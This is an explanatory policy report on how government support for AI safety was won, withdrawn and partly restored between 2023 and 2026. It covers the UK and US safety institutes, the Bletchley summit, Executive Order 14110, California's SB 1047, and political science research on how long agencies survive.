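# Why government support for AI safety is politically fragile: how it was won, withdrawn and partly restored, 2023 to 2026

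## What government support consists of and how it can be withdrawn

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether through misuse, accidents or humans losing control of a system. Universities, charities and a few companies did most of this work until 2023, when national governments joined in. Governments have since founded institutes to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), issued orders, held summits and passed laws. Several have cancelled, renamed or redirected part of what they built, and some later restored part of it.

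Government support for AI safety varies widely in strength. A prime minister can warn about AI in a speech, or a parliament can pass a law requiring models to be tested, but a later prime minister can drop the warning much more easily than the law. The seven recurring forms of support below are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

| Form of support | Who can undo it | By what act | How fast |
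|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or personal pledge | The speaker or any successor | Changing the message or dropping the subject | At once |
| Summit declaration | Each signatory government, for itself | Ignoring the text, or refusing to sign the next one | At once, though outsiders may notice only at the next summit |
| Voluntary agreement with companies | Either side | A company stops giving access, or a government stops asking for it | Days to weeks |
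| Executive order | The president | Signing another order | The same day |
| Administrative unit without a statute | The minister or department head above it | Reorganising it, rewriting its mandate or removing its director | Weeks to months |
| Appropriation (money the legislature votes for a stated purpose) | The legislature | Voting less, or nothing | At the next budget, which in the US comes every year |
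| Statute | The legislature, in the US with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto | Passing a repeal or an amendment | Usually months or years in the US, faster where one party controls a parliament |

Executive action covers measures that a president or minister can take alone and a successor can undo alone, such as issuing an executive order or setting up a unit without a statute. A president uses an executive order to direct how federal agencies use powers and money they already have. Revoking the order stops new work under it, but some results last longer. For instance, an agency normally has to go through public notice and comment again to repeal a formal regulation it has already issued.

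A statute stays in force until its opponents have the votes to repeal it, but an annual appropriation expires on its own, so its supporters have to win a new vote every year. A majority in one chamber of Congress may therefore be able to block funding for a law that it can't repeal because the other chamber objects.

### What a safety institute is

Most of the later disputes concern safety institutes, government bodies that test frontier models and study their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in 2023. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* (Kore and Dhawan, 2025) lists three tasks for such a body: evaluating advanced models, improving the science of measuring their risks, and passing information between governments, companies and universities. The evaluations include red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model behave harmfully, and automated tests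 of what it can do. Testers also study how much a model helps a person do something dangerous and how it behaves when acting with some autonomy.

An AI safety institute sees a model before release because the company agrees to give it access. It does not certify the model as safe, and it generally has no power to regulate. The European Union's AI Office is an exception because it also enforces the AI Act.

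Governments have funded their institutes on very different terms. In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* put the British institute's initial funding at over £100 million, with a commitment to hold its yearly budget at the 2024/25 level until 2030. The American institute had $10 million for 2024/25, which Congress would have to renew each year. Canada had set aside 50 million Canadian dollars over five years. A multi-year commitment is safer than a yearly vote, but it is still a spending plan that a later government can revise.

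A typical AI safety institute depends on its place inside a government department, a budget line, voluntary agreements with companies and a leader's goodwill. Different people can take each of these away.

### Public attention and policy windows

Governments tend to create such bodies while the public is alarmed, and alarm fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the classic account of how this happens, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle of five stages. At first, only some experts and interest groups worry about a bad condition. A dramatic event then brings "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", when people are frightened but confident that somebody can fix the problem soon. Gradually they realise that a real solution costs a great deal and requires sacrifices from those who benefit from things as they are. Interest then declines as people become discouraged, uncomfortable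 or bored, and a newer issue takes over. Finally, the problem enters a "twilight realm" of lesser attention, though interest occasionally revives.

Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that hurt a minority much more than everyone else, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that do not stay exciting for long. AI safety partly fits this description. Few voters have suffered the harms, many of which are still only predicted, and both AI companies and their users gain from rapid development. But new models and incidents keep appearing, so the issue may return to the front pages more often than public transport does.

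He was more hopeful about institutions. He wrote that the bodies governments create at the height of concern "almost always persist", and pointed to the Office of Economic Opportunity, an anti-poverty agency from the 1960s that was still running. Congress replaced it with another agency in January 1975, less than three years after he wrote. The timing he described has better support. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, a 1985 study of US federal bodies, found that organisational activity peaks with public concern or just after it. If that holds for AI, public interest will probably be falling for most of a new institute's early life.

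The political scientist John Kingdon studied how attention to an issue leads to a decision. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, summarises his 1984 model as three separate streams: problems, policies and politics. A policy can pass when the streams meet, which requires that people are paying attention to a problem, a workable solution already exists, and policymakers have both the motive and the opportunity to adopt it. Kingdon called such a moment a window. According to Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), many windows open but most close before anyone uses them, so advocates may need to prepare solutions before the attention comes.

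According to a summary of Kingdon's book from the Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, a change of government or national mood can open a policy window. The window closes when the crisis passes, the problem seems fixed, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges.

When the opportunity to change policy is short, executive action is more likely to succeed than legislation. A president can sign an order within months of an alarm, while a bill may still be in committee when attention has moved elsewhere. Supporters then end up with whatever measures they could get in time, which are often the easiest for a successor to undo. Elections can also create opportunities to change policy, but they do so for opponents as well as supporters.

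### How much a statute protects an agency

In *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), the political scientist David Lewis tested how much difference a law makes to the survival of US agencies. He found that 251 of the 426 agencies the federal government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997. That is 59 per cent, although his article gives 62. He then estimated each agency's hazard rate, the probability that it ends in a given year if it has survived until then.

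Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as agencies that rested on executive action. Lewis gives two reasons: abolishing them requires Congress to act, and they can more easily win allies on the committees that write their laws and approve their budgets. An agency's hazard of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office at its founding. Agencies founded when one party controlled both Congress and the White House were about 20 per cent less likely to survive ten years if the other party later gained control of both.

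These figures may not fully apply to AI. Lewis left out research bodies and also offices too small to be listed in the government's own manual, and a testing unit inside a larger agency resembles both. Congress may also pass statutes mainly for agencies that already have broad backing, in which case some of the protection that seems to come from the statute would come from that backing.

A statute that creates an agency can also give its head a fixed term, require a balance of parties on its board, or exempt its budget from White House review. Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, found that US agencies with such protections last longer than others. He argues that an agency the president cannot easily steer tends to stay closer to what the middle of Congress wants, so Congress has less reason to end it. He also states that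 a statute alone does not guarantee an agency's survival, because a new majority can pass a new law.

That caveat matters more in Britain, where a government with a majority can usually legislate as it likes. James, Petrovsky and colleagues followed British executive agencies from 1989 to 2012 and found that ministers tended to abolish agencies that earlier ministers had created, more so when an agency was getting close press attention. Agencies that missed performance targets were no more likely to be abolished. This suggests that good work alone may not protect a safety institute.

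### Why some reforms create their own defenders

Eric Patashnik, another political scientist, looked at what happens after a reform passes. His main example in *Reforms at Risk* (2008) is the US Tax Reform Act of 1986, which removed dozens of tax breaks in exchange for lower rates. Both parties applauded it, but over the next twenty years politicians from both added new tax breaks, and the coalition behind the reform fell apart. Patashnik argues that reforms last when they break up the arrangements their opponents depend on and when people and organisations "become invested" in the new system by building plans, careers or businesses around it.

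Patashnik and Zelizer (2013), in *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, explain why laws often fail to create groups that will defend them. Some laws spread their benefits too thinly. The Model Cities programme of the 1960s was meant to concentrate money on about a dozen distressed cities, but to win votes Congress made 227 congressional districts eligible without increasing the total funding, and no group cared enough to defend the programme. Other laws deliver their benefits too late. Medicare, the health insurance scheme for older Americans, avoided this problem because it was running within about a year of its passage in 1965, and it soon had millions of recipients ready to protect it.

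A large initial majority helps, but it can disappear. In 1988 Congress voted overwhelmingly to extend Medicare's coverage. Opponents then falsely told older people that they would all pay the top premium of $800, and about a year later Congress repealed the law by large margins.

AI safety is at a disadvantage on this account because its benefit is an accident or attack that does not happen. That benefit is spread across everyone, and nobody can identify the people it saved. But Patashnik and Zelizer note that policies with diffuse benefits can last when they pay service providers, who then have an income to defend. For AI safety, the possible defenders are testing firms, researchers on government grants, security agencies that come to rely on test results, and AI companies that like showing customers a government test. However, the companies may also prefer the test to stay easy.

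Patashnik and Weaver (2020), in *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, criticize policy analysts for usually asking whether a proposal can pass and rarely whether it will build a constituency afterwards. Advocates who have only a short time to get a policy passed have reason to make the same mistake.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment, the closest American precedent for a safety institute, by ending its funding, without repealing the law that created it. Congress had set up the office in 1972 to give its members expert analysis of new technologies. A board of senators and representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. By 1995 it had roughly 140 permanent staff and cost about $22 million a year, a tiny fraction of the federal budget. Republicans had won Congress in the 1994 elections on a promise to cut government,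 and in 1995 they stopped the office's appropriation, so it closed that autumn.

Lewis's estimates suggest that changes of party roughly cancelled the protection the office got from its statute. In his model, a statute adds −0.73 to the exponent of an agency's risk multiplier, a president from a different party than at the founding adds +0.52, and a House majority from a different party adds +0.26, though this last estimate is statistically weak. The presidency and the House had both changed party between 1972 and 1995, so the combined multiplier is exp(−0.73 + 0.52 + 0.26), or about 1.05. This left the office with about the same risk as an agency with no statute and no change of party.

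The calculation is only illustrative, and it probably gives the president too much weight. The office worked for Congress, and Bill Clinton was not trying to close it. Without the presidential term, the multiplier falls to about 0.6, so by this calculation the statute still gave the office some protection. The statute failed because the office's opponents controlled Congress, which funded it. The balanced board did not prevent this, and neither did the office's clients, who were the members of Congress themselves. No outside group depended on its reports the way older people depend on Medicare.

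Law, money, staff and political protectors can each fail separately. The EU's AI Office had a law and a budget, but the Centre for Future Generations found that more than 100 days after its launch in May 2024 it had hired neither a head for its AI safety unit nor a chief scientist. Staff are hard to find and keep because frontier companies pay far more than governments. Britain's institute had money and hired quickly, and the Centre credited much of its speed to strong backing from the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, who lost office in July 2024. An institute can survive for a while without one of these four supports, but probably not for long without two.

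### Withdrawal, change of aim, change of name and loss of capacity

A government hostile to an agency may abolish it, move its work elsewhere or leave it in place. In 1994 Republicans promised to end three US science agencies: the Bureau of Mines, the National Biological Service and the Geological Survey. According to Lewis, Congress abolished the Bureau of Mines, including its staff positions and most of its functions. It closed the National Biological Service as a separate body but moved most of its staff and work to the Geological Survey, which carried on as before.

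A government withdraws support, in the strict sense, when it stops the work or stops paying for it. If it only changes the aim, the staff and budget stay in place but serve a different purpose. A change of name alone may mean very little. Lewis counts an agency as ended if its name, location and functions have all changed, but not if only its name has.

Changes to a body's name and remit are often announced together, which makes them easy to confuse. The US testing centre, the Commerce Department unit founded as the AI Safety Institute, has had three names. Britain's institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. Kore and Dhawan report that it also dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit to concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, a change they call a fundamental pivot. This was a real loss for people worried mainly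 about social harm, but most of the work relevant to catastrophic misuse remained.

Loss of capacity is the form of withdrawal that is hardest to put a date on, because it requires no formal decision. A few senior testers leave for better-paid jobs, their posts stay empty, and companies begin to provide models later or with less access. The institute may keep its name, mandate and even its budget throughout, so the number of qualified people it employs and the models they have been able to test before release are better evidence of its capacity.

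## 2023: how heads of government came to back AI safety

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the British and American governments had each announced an institute to test frontier models, and 28 countries and the European Union had signed a statement that AI could cause catastrophic harm. Neither Parliament nor Congress had passed a law on the subject. Leaders used executive action because it was quick and, in Britain, because the prime minister did not want a law yet.

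### Who persuaded Rishi Sunak

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government at first wanted to attract AI companies to Britain, and in March 2023 it published a white paper proposing light regulation. Over the next few months, some scientists issued apocalyptic warnings about AI, and the government began telling journalists that it would take a harder line (Hayward, 2023, *Is the government’s approach to AI hardening?*).

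Some people around Downing Street had worried for longer. In *Mind games*, Phillips (2023) recalls that when he was an adviser there under Boris Johnson, his team often talked to researchers at AI companies. The researchers thought they were much closer to superintelligent AI than anyone was saying in public, and some were frightened by their own work.

On 24 May 2023 Sunak met the heads of three leading AI developers: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), two people with knowledge of the meeting said Sunak surprised his guests by turning from economic opportunities to dangers, and asked why they had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear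 war. He invited them to a summit in the autumn and got each of them to agree to let British officials test new models before release.

The timing doesn't fit, because the declaration, a single sentence published by the Center for AI Safety, only became public on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, or the sources may have mixed up two conversations.

Several of the people who then ran British AI policy came from the technology business. Ian Hogarth, an entrepreneur, chaired the government's new AI taskforce. Matt Clifford, who ran a start-up investment firm, spent ten weeks as one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit. Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser in Downing Street, led the work on both the institute and the summit, according to his official UK government biography, *Henry De Zoete*. He now directs the institute.

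Sunak set out his reasons on 26 October, in a speech the government published as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He said that only the companies were testing their models, while competing to build the best ones quickly, and that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. He quoted the statement about extinction, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that a leader had to act even if the odds were low, because the consequences would be so serious and so many developers were themselves worried.

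Sunak also said that leading the world in safe AI would bring Britain jobs and investment. He promised "not to rush to regulate", arguing that legislators could not write sensible laws for something they did not yet understand. He could therefore take the risk of extinction seriously without asking companies to do anything they had not already agreed to.

### The taskforce and its bargain with the companies

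The government had announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April, with an initial £100 million. It modelled the taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce from the pandemic, and the chair would have delegated authority to make decisions quickly, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Ministers wanted the taskforce to work on safety, but also to find uses for AI in the public sector and to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. When they turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November, they left the last two tasks with the department.

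By its first progress report, 81 days after its founding, the taskforce had recruited people with more than 50 years of combined experience at frontier companies, according to the Centre for Future Generations.

Access to the models was harder to get. On 12 June Sunak announced that the three companies would give "early or priority access", but TIME reports that officials were still trying to work out what that meant. They asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, partly because other governments might then ask for the same. Officials realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and dropped the request.

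They also feared that company staff would watch the tests and adjust a model to pass them. The companies eventually agreed not to log the tests or make individual testers identify themselves, and in return the testers agreed not to type in anything classified. To find out whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, for instance, testers could ask about a harmless one that required the same skills.

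TIME's account suggests that officials learned to value the companies' goodwill above almost everything else. Without a law, they had no other way to get access.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Two weeks earlier, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other governments to accept the words "catastrophic harm". He mostly got that wording in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its signatories, including the United States and China, recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional.

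They promised much less than this language might suggest. They would:

- identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them
- develop their own policies according to risk, while accepting that these might differ from country to country
- support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- meet again in 2024

The declaration contains no budget, no deadline for national policies and no test for models to pass. A week later, Clifford told MPs that it was a communiqué and created no formal obligations (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He thought the main achievement was putting AI safety on the international agenda at all, and said that in the summer his team would probably have been happy with that alone.

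On the second day a smaller group of governments, without China, met the companies to discuss testing. Clifford told the MPs that nine developers had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. The UK government's published record, *Safety Testing* (2023), is vaguer. Participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and expressed a "shared ambition" to put the session's outcomes into practice, but no company committed to providing a particular model by a particular date. Clifford said that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow".

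The governments also commissioned a report on the state of the science from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. They took the idea from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although this report would not recommend policies. South Korea and France agreed to host the next two summits. When an MP asked whether those would still be about safety, Clifford replied that both hosts had accepted on that basis but would set the agenda themselves.

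The British institute launched on the second day of the summit. Its mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Its first tests would cover misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, as well as harm to society, the strength of a model's safeguards, and loss of human control. The same document made the promised funding until 2030 conditional on the institute demonstrating "the continued requirement for that level of public funds".

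MPs on the committee had recommended a narrow AI bill, but the government did not include one in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the committee he had seen no evidence that existing regulators lacked the powers they needed. The institute therefore began without a statutory basis.

### The American commitments and Executive Order 14110

The United States began with voluntary commitments from companies. In July 2023 President Joe Biden announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and eight more companies joined in September. They promised to test their models before release, partly with outside experts, and to protect the models' weights from theft. They also promised to share information about risks, report publicly on what their models could do, and develop ways to mark AI-generated content.

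Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, worked at the US institute from April 2024 to January 2025. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025), he doubts that companies needed much persuasion to agree to testing. He argues that a company whose models the government has tested can credibly say "we are not grading our own homework", and may be better protected if it is sued after something goes wrong. He took no part in the negotiations, so this is his reading of the companies' incentives. It fits what happened next, as no company he knew of had pulled out by March 2025. But the same incentive gives a company little reason to accept a test that would delay a valuable product.

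Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the summit. Much of it instructed federal agencies on subjects such as discrimination, privacy and jobs, but the important part for frontier developers was the reporting duties. Biden told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company that was training, or planned to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and the results of red-team tests.

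Anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and computing power. At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take just under 12 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Real training is less efficient, so it would more realistically take about a month. No publicly known model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order, which was aimed at the next generation of models.

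A president needs authority from Congress to impose duties like these on private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, during the Korean War, to direct industry towards military needs, and which also lets the government demand information from companies. This spared him a vote on a new law, but the power to demand information did not let the government forbid anything, so a company had to report a worrying test result but could still release the model. The Commerce Department proposed a regulation for regular reporting in September 2024 and had not finished it when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

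### An institute on spare money

Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute while she was in Britain for the summit. The administration placed it in the Commerce Department, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, came from the White House in February 2024. Reich was roughly the fifth person to join. Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, joined the same day and took charge of the tests.

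According to Reich, Congress never authorised or funded the institute, and it had to run on "couch change" left in the department's budget. He contrasts it with the far larger team in the same department that ran the CHIPS Act, a law subsidising semiconductor factories. He says one of his own chief qualifications was that he cost the government nothing. Stanford lent him under an arrangement that lets universities and foundations pay for people to work as federal employees. By the summer the institute had perhaps 20 to 25 staff.

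In March 2024 Congress allowed NIST to spend up to $10 million on the institute, so "never funded" is slightly too strong. But Congress passed no law to establish the institute or give it duties.

The US institute also got access to models late. It did not sign agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release until August 2024, 13 months after the first White House commitments.

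### Why expert briefing worked

Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* gives two reasons why experts had such influence in 2023, with Sunak as the main example. First, politicians knew they understood little about AI and urgently wanted someone to explain it. Few people could, and many of those who could were worried about AI, so politicians heard the warnings along with the explanations. Second, parties had not yet taken sides. An advocate could talk to a conservative about national security and to a progressive about restraining big technology companies, and neither would recognise the proposal as something their opponents had wanted the year before. Leicht thinks both advantages later disappeared.

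In June 2023, Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, both put their names to the Tony Blair Institute's report *A New National Purpose*. It urged the government to have its AI taskforce report directly to the prime minister.

Reich says that around 2015, people who worried about AI talked about existential risk, and few officials paid attention. Later they talked about catastrophic risk and showed national security officials demonstrations of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon. "And it worked," he says, though he can't name anyone who planned the change in message.

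These accounts probably give the briefings too much credit. Policymakers were already in "a state of panic" by June, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), and that panic owed a lot to ChatGPT and the extinction statement. The experts' requests were also easy to grant, because a testing institute and a summit cost little, took nothing from any large group of voters, and suited the companies. The briefings do not show that the same politicians would have accepted a costly law.

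### The dispute over present harms and distant risks

Just before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in a letter that the event had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Gill writes in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit is a bold gamble* that critics complained of "a narrow cast list and a doom-laden focus", but he thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead.

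Some of the criticism concerned who influenced the government. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) warned that private interests could sway the taskforce. Around the same time, the government dismissed a board of eight independent advisers who had once been expected to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms, as reported in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*.

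Critics worried that talk of extinction would crowd out action on harms already occurring, such as biased decisions about housing or policing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* later argued, similarly, that existential risk often drew attention away from enforcing existing laws.

Clifford and Mian answered these criticisms to the MPs. Clifford rejected the division between long-term and short-term risks, because he expected much more powerful models within a year. Mian called the split between civil society groups and technical organisations "massively oversold", and said that both had attended. They also pointed out that bias had been on the agenda. At one session, the institute's staff had shown that a model gave less ambitious advice when the user seemed to be working class.

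The committee's chair, Greg Clark, was not satisfied. He asked for the British equivalent of the detailed American instructions on issues such as tenant screening and predicting reoffending. Mian mentioned a voluntary scheme for public bodies to publish records of the algorithms they used, but Clark said that it had produced six reports in more than a year. His complaint was fair, because the government had found £100 million and new staff for frontier risks but mostly relied on existing regulators for present harms. The complaint is weaker against Biden, whose order covered both.

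Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use and modify, had a separate fear that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of a few large American companies. On the eve of the summit, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published an open letter arguing that openness makes AI safer because more people can inspect it. The signatories included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. The main reply was that nobody can take back a dangerous model after publishing it.

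The governments did not settle this argument in 2023. Sunak's team invited Mistral, a French open-source company, to the testing session, and Clifford told MPs that open source was one of the hardest points in the negotiations. Biden's order only asked for a study of the risks and benefits. Small developers were also far below the order's computing threshold, so it did them little immediate harm. But they had reason to wonder whether a later government would lower the threshold.

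### What depended on one leader, one order or no vote

Sunak had to hold an election by January 2025, and Biden's term ended that same month.

| Commitment made in 2023 | What it depended on | What the legislature had voted for |
|---|---|---|
| British leadership on AI safety | Sunak's personal interest | Nothing |
| Bletchley Declaration | Each signatory's goodwill | Nothing |
| Further safety summits | The South Korean and French hosts | Nothing |
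| Early British access to models | Agreements that companies could leave | Nothing |
| UK institute | A ministerial decision and a conditional promise of money until 2030 | The department's budget, but no statute for the institute |
| White House commitments | The companies' word | Nothing |
| Reports on large training runs | One executive order | The Defense Production Act of 1950, but nothing specific to AI |
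| US institute | A decision by the administration, spare money and loaned staff | Permission in 2024 to spend up to $10 million, but no founding statute |

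## 2024: companies, investors and parties organise against AI safety rules

Sunak and Biden had mostly asked AI companies for things the companies had already offered. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill to make some of those offers compulsory. It would have required developers of the largest models to test them and take reasonable care to prevent them from causing a catastrophe. California's legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. During those months, investors, companies and members of Congress put together the main arguments that opponents of AI safety rules still use.

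### What SB 1047 required

According to the final text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the threshold in Biden's order, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model, meaning they trained it further on new data, took over responsibility for the result if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

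The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing operations in the bill's threshold for new models. The bill therefore applied to models that nobody had released yet. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but not the $100 million cost threshold. As computing became cheaper, some powerful models might have cost less than that to train and so not been covered.

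The developer of a covered model would have had to:

- protect it from theft, including by well-resourced hackers, before training began
- be able to shut down every copy under its own control
- publish a safety and security protocol describing its tests and safeguards, with trade secrets removed
- assess before release whether the model could cause a "critical harm", and hold it back if the risk was unreasonable
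- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours

Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model doing, with little human oversight, something that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere did not count.

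The attorney general could sue for up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for the cheapest covered model. These penalties applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

### The amendments and Anthropic's position

The state Senate passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. Most of the lobbying and most of the concessions came afterwards. In June, for example, the Assembly committee removed a clause that let developers exempt a model by certifying it as harmless before they trained it. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that nobody could test a model before it was trained.

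On 23 July Anthropic (2024) told legislators that it did not support the bill but would if they made the changes it listed. The company wanted developers to write their own protocols and face liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe. It did not want the state to decide in advance what a good protocol contained, because its own policy was less than a year old and staff had found it ambiguous when they first applied it to a product.

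| What Anthropic asked for in July | What legislators did in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to another state agency |
| Before any harm occurs, punish only missing or ignored protocols, false statements about them, and imminent dangers | Narrowed the penalties, but let the attorney general seek court orders to enforce the whole law |
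| Consider the quality of the protocol when judging whether a developer took reasonable care | Agreed |
| Remove the references to perjury | Agreed |
| Drop the rules on uniform pricing | Agreed |
| Drop the rule that cloud companies must identify large customers | Kept the rule |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Kept the 72-hour limit |
| Protect only direct employees who report problems | Kept protection for contractors too |

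On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill was now about halfway between the original and what Anthropic had suggested. Anthropic (2024) concluded that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. The AI Now Institute later said the company had "waffled". That is a little unfair, because in July Anthropic had promised support only if it got every change. But the letter was not the clear endorsement that the bill's supporters had hoped for from the frontier company best known for safety.

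### Who took which side

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both pioneers of modern AI, supported it, as did the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In their 2024 *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, they called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation". The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also endorsed it.

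The best-organised opponents were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and the start-up incubator Y Combinator. More than 140 companies signed Y Combinator's letter, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. OpenAI opposed the bill the same day Anthropic cautiously approved it. The AI Now Institute points out that OpenAI's Sam Altman had told Congress only fifteen months earlier that regulation was "essential". ThePrint reported that Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with concerns, and that Meta warned the bill would make California unfavourable to AI development.

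Y Combinator's letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener (2024) rightly called this a scare tactic, since perjury requires a deliberate lie. But the bill's perjury clause was flawed because, as Andreessen Horowitz (2024) noted, executives would have had to swear to forecasts of how much harm a model might do, and their lawyers would probably have told them to list every conceivable danger. Legislators removed the clause in August.

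Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Gandhi, replying for Encode Justice in *Setting the Record Straight*, found it surprising that members of a gridlocked Congress would obstruct a state trying to act.

The amendments won over few of these opponents, but both chambers passed the final text at the end of August by margins of about three to one.

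### Whether the harms were speculative

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, opposed the bill on scientific grounds. Lofgren (2024) argued that it relied on NIST guidance that did not exist yet, and that there were no standard tests that could reliably show whether a model could cause a critical harm. She also objected that the bill largely ignored discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, which were already hurting people. In a second letter, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the way to prevent a biological or chemical attack was to control the physical tools needed to make the weapon.

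Exaggerated warnings can also weaken advocates' political influence. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that advocates gave some officials too urgent a sense of the danger from AI-designed pathogens, and that they lost credibility when later evidence suggested that current models added little risk.

Supporters replied that the law had to come before the evidence was complete. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in perhaps one to three years. In the scientific report that governments had commissioned at Bletchley, Bengio's group acknowledged that early measures might prove unnecessary but warned that waiting could "make mitigation impossible" if capabilities jumped suddenly (quoted in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

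Lofgren's evidence concerned existing models, which the bill did not cover. Her point about immature science is stronger, but it mainly counts against detailed rules, and SB 1047 let developers write most of their own. The lack of agreed standards was still a problem for the bill, because a court would have had to decide what "reasonable care" meant without them.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill was unnecessary because making a bioweapon or launching a large cyberattack is already a crime. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade group, objected in a coalition letter that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Anthropic replied that AI differs from other tools because a developer can train a model to refuse to help with an attack. A laptop manufacturer can't realistically prevent a terrorist from planning one on its machine, so courts would rightly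 not blame it.

### Innovation, departing companies and China

American software companies have mostly been free to research, build and publish without involving a regulator until they sell something to consumers. Andreessen Horowitz credited much of the industry's success to this freedom, which SB 1047 would have limited by imposing duties before training began. The firm also noted that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs between 2022 and 2023. Lofgren feared that companies would leave California or stop releasing models there. Meta had just decided not to release an advanced model in the European Union because of EU rules.

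Wiener replied that moving would achieve nothing, because the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. The state's privacy law works the same way, and critics had wrongly predicted an exodus over that too. But the bill's text did not mention doing business in California, and Andreessen Horowitz argued that courts presume a state law applies only within the state. Whether Wiener was right therefore depended on how a judge would read the bill. A company could also still withhold a product from California, although few would want to give up such a large market.

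The burden of complying was probably modest for the companies concerned. They had already promised the White House they would test their models, and Anthropic judged compliance feasible after applying similar rules of its own to two product launches.

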